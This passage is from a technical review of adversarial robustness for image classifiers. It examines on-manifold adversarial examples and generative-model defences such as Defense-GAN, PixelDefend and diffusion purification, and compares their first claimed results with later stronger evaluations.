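The objection about the true class is stronger for generators that cover all classes. When Stutz and colleagues used one VAE-GAN for the whole dataset, some examples crossed into another class even with a tighter limit on the change to the latent code. Defense-GAN's generator also covers all digits. Jalal and colleagues' face pairs often mixed features that the classifier associates with men and women, and differed in details such as facial hair, so the correct label may have been unclear.

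Keeping the altered image close to the original reduces this problem but does not remove it. The evidence that the misclassified digits kept their true class is the distance limit and sample images, rather than a count of how people would label them. Some of the 97% of digits on which Defense-GAN failed may have become ambiguous, but nearly all of them would have to be ambiguous for the defence to count as effective.

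### Errors on a manifold that is known exactly

Another reply is that a generator's range is not the true data manifold, so in-range adversarial examples might be artefacts of an imperfect generator, such as images that lie between two classes. A distance test that uses the same generator would still accept these examples, because they are in the generator's range. But if the reply is correct, a better generator would solve the problem.

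Researchers can check for adversarial examples on the data manifold by using artificial data whose manifold is known. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search restricted to the spheres still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search did not change any point's true class, because it kept the radius fixed and the radius alone determines the class.

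Their bound on the distance to the nearest error explains this. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. At 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the distance is at most about 0.10 when n = 500.

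A similar argument applies to a generator with Gaussian latent codes. Suppose it produces images of a single class and the classifier gets 1% of them wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all codes lie within 2.33 of a code whose image is misclassified, and at least 95% lie within 4, whatever the latent dimension k. By comparison, two random codes are typically 14 apart when k = 100. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, at least half of its images lie within 2.33 · L of a misclassified image in its range.

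*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) studies robustness for smooth generators of this kind and distinguishes perturbations that stay in the generator's range from arbitrary ones. The smallest arbitrary perturbation that changes the classifier's answer is never larger than the smallest one that stays in the range, which is consistent with the distances of 1.45 and 2.1 that Athalye and colleagues found.

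These results do not make in-range adversarial examples unavoidable for images. The bound is weak if L is large or the error rate is extremely small. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) estimated the theoretical limit on robustness for class-specific generators and found it far above what the best classifiers of the time achieved. The paper concludes that earlier claims that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. More robust classifiers may therefore be possible, but the gap does not prove that anyone can build them.

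Errors are not inevitable on the spheres either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between data points gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. In many dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. That distance is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one, so a threshold just above 1.41 links nearly all pairs of points on the inner sphere and leaves points on the outer sphere unconnected.

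The dimension of 500 is also much higher than most estimates for image data. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their training procedure in 10 to 90 dimensions, they found no errors. At 99% accuracy, their formula gives roughly 0.65 in 13 dimensions, more than six times the value in 500. The geometry of the spheres may therefore explain little about MNIST if its intrinsic dimension is near 13, and more if it is closer to 150.

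Adversarial examples have been found on the manifold itself in two image datasets where the manifold is known. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples that were simply rotated, sheared, shifted or rescaled versions of the original letter. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) built a dataset with a known manifold from photographs. They trained a StyleGAN on ImageNet pictures from ten broad classes, then replaced 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images with their closest matches in the generator's output, so that the generator's range was the exact manifold of the new dataset. A classifier trained normally on these images was 74.7% accurate, but attacks within the range reduced its accuracy to 0.3%.

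A better approximation of the manifold therefore does not by itself remove the problem. The result on photographs still depends on whether small changes to StyleGAN's codes preserve the true class, which is harder to verify than the radius of a sphere.

### On-manifold errors as ordinary mistakes

Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-manifold adversarial example is a generalisation error, a mistake on an input that the data source could have produced. To test this, they varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. On FONTS, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error. The success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly depended on test error.

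In that case, more data or better training can reduce the errors that a distance test cannot detect. The distance test might then catch off-manifold attacks while an accurate classifier classifies the rest correctly.

A network with a low test error can still have errors close to most points. The network of Gilmer and colleagues did, even though 20 million test points had revealed no errors. Under their formula, increasing the average distance to an error from 0.10 to 0.21 in 500 dimensions requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about 0.00017%, a factor of 6,000. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to measure an error rate that low.

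In experiments by Gilmer and colleagues, a simple network with quadratic units, an architecture suited to the problem, learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, the same network had adversarial examples, although the researchers estimated that a random point would practically never be one.

Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on on-manifold adversarial examples. This considerably improved accuracy on unaltered FONTS images, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate. With the single generator for all classes, accuracy fell slightly below that of normal training, because some training examples had crossed into another class and no longer matched their labels.

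### Training on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues turned their search for close pairs into a training method, the robust manifold defence. It penalises a classifier for giving different outputs to two similar generated images, and alternates this penalty with ordinary adversarial training on real images. The generator is used only during training, so the classifier takes new images directly, without a search or a projection.

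The theoretical version of this method uses a limit of 2η + 2ε. If x lies within η of the range, an image x′ within ε of x lies within η + ε of it, so the generated images nearest to x and x′ are at most 2η + 2ε apart. This bounds only the distances between images. A classifier could treat the two generated images alike and still misclassify x′, because x′ can lie off the range, where the penalty does not apply. Ordinary adversarial training has to cover that case.

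On MNIST, they trained against perturbations with ℓ2 length up to 1.5 and measured accuracy on attacked test images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness.

| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | TRADES | Robust manifold defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the generated pairs help because they are not based on training images. Adversarial training alone could reach 100% robustness on the training set while staying at about 90% on the test set. Training on too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's artefacts and end up guessing at random. The generator was a VAE, so the result does not show that a GAN would work as well.

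All of these figures come from projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack could lower them. Raising the attack budget by two thirds reduced the accuracy of the robust manifold defence by only one percentage point, compared with 14 points for adversarial training and 22 for TRADES. According to Athalye and colleagues, an attack that hardly benefits from a larger budget is one sign of obfuscated gradients. The classifier may really be that robust, but confirming it would require tests with other kinds of attack.

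### Training against both kinds of attack

Lin and colleagues also used a generator only during training. Their dual-manifold training combines adversarial examples from pixel space with examples from the generator's latent space. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar combination on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares accuracy on unaltered images, under attacks in pixel space and under attacks along the range.

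| Data | Training examples | Unaltered | Pixel-space attack | Attack along the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Xiao and colleagues) | Unaltered | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| | Pixel-space attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| | Attacks along the range | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| | Both kinds | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (Xiao and colleagues) | Unaltered | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | Pixel-space attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
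| | Attacks along the range | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| | Both kinds | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| Projected ImageNet (Lin and colleagues) | Unaltered | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | Pixel-space attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| | Attacks along the range | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| | Both kinds | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Robustness to one kind of attack hardly carries over to the other. On MNIST, the combination almost solves both problems, at least against the attacks tested. On photographs, most attacks along the range still succeed even after training against them. The evidence that training can remove the errors a distance test misses is therefore good for digits but much weaker for photographs.

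Xiao and colleagues' results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 independently support the overall pattern. The ImageNet results in their paper repeat Lin and colleagues' figures, so they do not confirm them separately.

The two attack columns are not directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues limit the change to the latent code and note that the resulting image can be far from the original. They use class-specific generators to preserve the label, but some images may differ too much from the original to count as slight alterations. Low accuracy in the last column therefore does not mean that an attacker could succeed within an ordinary perturbation budget.

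For a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues kept the ℓ2 budget fixed and restricted attacks on CIFAR-10 to certain directions in pixel space. A normally trained classifier had 12% accuracy when attacks could use only the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, and 22% when they could use only the 500 in which images vary least. This fits with what Peng and colleagues found, that classifier gradients overlap with the range slightly more than chance would predict. But Pope and Huang and their colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 has only 13 to 34 dimensions, far fewer than 500, so many of the supposedly on-manifold changes probably leave the manifold.

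Lin and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the original photographs, which lie outside the generator's range. Compared with adversarial training in pixel space alone, dual-manifold training, which also uses the generator, raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 71.1% to 74.7%. Under an attack that adds artificial fog, which neither training method had used, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.3%. Under the standard pixel-space attack, which pixel-space training targets directly, accuracy fell from 37.3% to 34.6%.

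## Whether other generative models make the assumption hold

Defense-GAN may have failed because its GAN was a poor model of the data, or because attackers can find adversarial examples close to the data however good the model is. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, write that researchers usually blame GANs for leaving out parts of the data, some alternatives for producing poor images, and the defences for lacking randomness. If that is right, the same kind of defence should work with a better generative model, and several groups have tried this.

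### Raising the likelihood

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, replaced the GAN with PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

PixelCNN has no latent code, and its range excludes nothing, since every image has some probability. Closeness to the data therefore means high likelihood instead of a short distance. PixelDefend looks for the image x* with the highest p(x*) that satisfies

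‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

and gives it to the classifier. An exact search would take too long, so the method goes through the image once and sets each value to the most probable one within the limit. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 16 of the 255 brightness levels.

Because of this limit, PixelDefend cannot turn an unusual photograph into a very different one, as projection onto a GAN's range can. But the most probable image within the limit may not have the right class. If an attacker has changed each value by up to 8 levels, the original image is within 16 levels of the altered one, and so is every other adversarial example the attacker could have made under the same 8-level limit, so the search could end at any of them. Song and colleagues also note that a very large limit would turn all images into the single most probable one.

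PixelDefend raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack Song and colleagues tried at ε = 8/255, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 85%. When they tried to attack the purification and the classifier together, they got no usable gradient. They also argued that few perturbations would fool both networks, because the two were trained separately.

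Athalye and colleagues later reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% at the same perturbation budget, so the earlier evaluation had missed adversarial examples. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

### Classifying by the closest class

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, objected to projection itself. Many adversarial examples look like ordinary data, they argued, and the classifier that receives the projected image is as vulnerable as before. So they removed the classifier. They trained a separate VAE for each digit and searched the latent codes of each decoder G_c for the highest value of

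−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z)

where σ is fixed and the penalty is larger for less probable codes. The digit with the highest score is the answer. Apart from the penalty and some rescaling, this method picks the class whose range is closest to the image.

An image can then be far from every range and still get the right label, provided that the range of its true class is the closest. Let d_y be the distance from x to the range of the true class and d_c the distance to the closest wrong one. A perturbation changes each distance by at most its own length, so it cannot change the answer if it is shorter than

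(d_c − d_y) / 2

Schott and colleagues derived a bound that reduces to this one if the penalty is left out. A handwritten 6 that lies 2 away from the nearest generated 6 and 5 away from the nearest generated image of any other digit would still be classified as a 6 after any perturbation shorter than 1.5. The bound holds for all attacks, but only if the search finds the closest output for each class. Schott and colleagues start the search from the best of 8,000 random codes per class and report that they generally get very close to the minimum.

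Schott and colleagues tested their method with many attacks, including one designed for it, and reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time for three measures of perturbation size: the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm and the number of changed pixels. For the ℓ∞ norm, adversarial training did better when perturbations were limited to 0.3, but a version of their method that first turns each pixel black or white would have done better at a limit of 0.35. Most of the adversarial examples they found had moved towards the visual boundary between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too, as one would hope with a robust classifier. However, they could not rule out that better attacks exist.

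*Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) did the same with a single Wasserstein GAN that also takes the class as input. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Data | Unaltered | Black-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Adversarial training, white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5% | 96% | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.5% | 72–78% | 36.9% | 71.7% |

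The white-box attacks do more damage than the black-box ones, as expected, which makes these results more credible than Defense-GAN's original ones. On MNIST, however, projected gradient descent (PGD) lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than single-step FGSM did, so a better attack might lower it further. On clothing images, the method is clearly worse than adversarial training, possibly because similar garments lie close together, which leaves little difference between d_c and d_y.

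Distance alone was also a poor way to identify the class. When Alirezaei and Tasdizen removed the penalty on improbable codes, accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits fell from 97.5% to 86.7%. The generator can probably match some digits with outputs of the wrong class that it would almost never sample.

Colour photographs make the guarantee harder to obtain. A perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7, so the closest wrong class would have to be at least 3.5 farther away than the right one. The images that Webster and colleagues found by inverting a DCGAN were about 13 away from the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs they were meant to match. The search also has to be repeated for each class, so 1,000 classes would require two million steps per image with the ten searches of 200 steps per class that Alirezaei and Tasdizen used.

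### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses a diffusion model and needs no search. It first mixes the input with random noise:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel value, where values run from −1 to 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Each step also adds a little fresh noise, so the same input gives a slightly different result every time.

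Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a formula that shows what a perfect diffusion model would do. The probability of ending at an image x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

where p is the density of natural images. Defense-GAN looks for the closest output, however improbable, and PixelDefend for the most probable image within a fixed limit. Diffusion purification weighs probability against closeness, and the amount of noise sets the balance.

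Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, which raises 1 − α from 0.012 to 0.606 and lowers the factor in front of the squared distance from about 41 to 0.3. The result has to match the input almost exactly, including the perturbation, when there is little noise, but it can become a picture of something else when there is a lot.

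At 100 steps, α is about 0.9. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 per pixel value, while a perturbation of 8/255 is at most 0.06 on the same scale. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the noise has a length of about 18 and the perturbation at most 3.3. Because the two are almost at right angles, their sum has a length of only about 18.1. The diffusion model therefore receives what looks like an ordinary noisy photograph, and it removes most of the perturbation's off-manifold part along with the noise.

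The noise doesn't erase the perturbation, though. Along the perturbation's direction, random noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, about a tenth of the perturbation's length. A network that responds strongly to that direction could still detect the perturbation. The noise therefore protects well against perturbations chosen without regard to the diffusion model, but an attacker can look for directions to which the model is sensitive.

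Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. According to one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of unaltered and attacked images never grows as noise is added. This is correct, but it does not say how small the divergence is at the noise level in use. The other theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the original to

‖δ‖ + (two terms that grow with the noise)

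This limit is lowest with no noise, when it equals the length of the perturbation. It explains why too much noise is harmful but doesn't prove that purification removes anything.

The expected trade-off appeared in experiments. Lee and Kim found that as they added noise, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked ones rose until 200 steps and then fell. Nie and colleagues found that the best amount of noise also depends on the attack. An attack that slightly shifts pixels required twice as many steps as ℓ∞ perturbations, and a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect.

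### A comparison of generative models

Nie and colleagues compared several generative models on the task of telling whether the person in a portrait wears glasses. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Purification | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| GAN, search for the code | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, encoder and search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
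| Diffusion | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The three methods that did best on unaltered portraits did worst on attacked ones. A method that reproduces every detail of a face can also reproduce the perturbation. Diffusion keeps less detail, which may partly explain its advantage over the GANs, rather than a better model of faces.

The attack, BPDA, also favoured diffusion. It replaces the defence's gradient with an approximation, here by treating purification as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works well against simple filters but poorly against diffusion, which noticeably changes even images that haven't been attacked. Lee and Kim report that on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA at a budget of 8/255, but only 46.8% under an attack whose gradients followed the purification more closely.

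### First claims and later evaluations

For their main results, Nie and colleagues calculated gradients through the whole purification with a memory-saving numerical method, rather than relying on BPDA, and used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under this evaluation, DiffPure appeared to beat the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Lee and Kim showed that the numerical method gave poor gradients and that AutoAttack is weaker than PGD against a randomised defence. The table compares the claims with later evaluations.

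| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | First claimed | Re-evaluated | Best adversarially trained model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% | 32% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.8% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% | 38.7% | 39.1% |

The last column uses Song and colleagues' evaluation of PixelDefend and Lee and Kim's evaluation of DiffPure, with classifiers of the same type and size as DiffPure's. Lee and Kim used adversarially trained models from 2019 to 2022, so later progress in adversarial training would widen its lead on CIFAR-10 and could give it one on ImageNet.

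A better generative model helped on CIFAR-10, where DiffPure kept far more accuracy than PixelDefend under re-evaluation. DiffPure still kept less than adversarial training, which needs no generative model to classify an image. *ADBM* (2024) also re-evaluated DiffPure with full gradients and reported a similar 45.8%. The gap between DiffPure and adversarial training was wider on SVHN, with 34.3% for DiffPure and 60.9% for adversarial training at 8/255.

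On ImageNet, DiffPure and adversarial training performed about equally well. Such tests are slow, and Lee and Kim's attack used a tenth as many steps on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues tested only 512 images, which makes an accuracy near 40% uncertain by about two percentage points. DiffPure's original three-point lead over adversarial training was therefore never well established.

DiffPure does protect against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training, which mostly protects against the kind used in training. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, a model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 49% accuracy under them, but only 19% under ℓ2 perturbations of length 1 and 5% under small shifts of pixels. DiffPure had 70%, 71% and 55% under the same attacks. DiffPure's figures come from its original evaluation and are probably too high, but it trains without any attacks,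 so nothing in its training favours one kind. For ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5, it matched adversarial training even in Lee and Kim's tests.

Combining the two defences can work less well than adversarial training alone. When Lee and Kim put diffusion purification in front of an adversarially trained classifier, its accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 noising steps and to 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from the same combination, but they used the weaker evaluation.

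A variant called GDMP, which steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input, shows how misleading a weak evaluation can be. On CIFAR-10, the strongest steering raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 87.7% to 93.8%. Accuracy under BPDA barely changed, from 75.2% to 74.0%. Under Lee and Kim's attack, however, it fell from 38.4% to 6.9%, because the steering had preserved the perturbation along with the photograph.

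### Purification or chance

DiffPure's random noise could protect a classifier by helping to remove the perturbation, or by making the defence so unpredictable that the attacker struggles to find a perturbation that works every time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested these explanations by letting the attacker know the random choices in advance. It concludes that the robustness comes mainly from randomness and that diffusion-based purification models lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations.

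Other results support this only in part. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. In a similar comparison by Lee and Kim, deterministic steps lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 37.2% with 100 noising steps, but made no clear difference with 200. Both experiments still added random noise at the start, so neither isolates the effect of purification. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response to an image, and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation.

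If a defence relies on chance, testing it once per image is not enough. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. This greatly improves the attacker's chances, as it does against an imperfect detector. A defence with 84% accuracy in a single test would survive ten independent attempts only 17% of the time. An adversarially trained classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker.

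Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. This standard is stricter than the one behind the 46.8%, and it is reasonable for a spam filter, for example, but less so for a system that blocks a sender after one failure. They also corrected gradient errors in earlier evaluations, including that of *DiffHammer*, and the robustness of diffusion purification fell below 17.19%. A majority vote over several purified copies recovered some of the robustness. Better gradients alone also made attacks considerably more successful in single tests, so 46.8% is an upper limit on DiffPure's accuracy.

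### Changes that a denoiser keeps

Kassis and colleagues argue that diffusion purification fails because attackers can make the diffusion model itself produce misleading images. In theory, a perfect diffusion model should produce unnatural images extremely rarely, but a real one is a neural network that makes errors. Their theorem treats the attack as a change to the network's weights, although the attack changes only the input. The theorem explains how an attack can work, but the evidence for how often it works comes from the experiments.

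On this account a better diffusion model would help, since it would have fewer errors to exploit. But it might not stop Kassis and colleagues' most successful attack, which makes smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together. The attack reduced robustness to about 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with majority voting. It limits its changes by a measure of visual similarity rather than an ℓ∞ budget, and some may be larger than such a budget would allow, so the result does not mean that accuracy at 8/255 is zero.

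*TARO* (2026) repeated this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 and also measured 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure. It suggests that a denoiser tends to leave smooth changes in place because they resemble the normal variation in natural images. If so, the altered images are the counterpart of adversarial examples inside a GAN's range, and a more accurate model of natural images would preserve the changes at least as well. Nobody has measured how close these images are to the data manifold, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. *TARO*'s new purification method kept substantially more accuracy under the same attack, but PixelDefend and DiffPure also did well in their developers' first tests.
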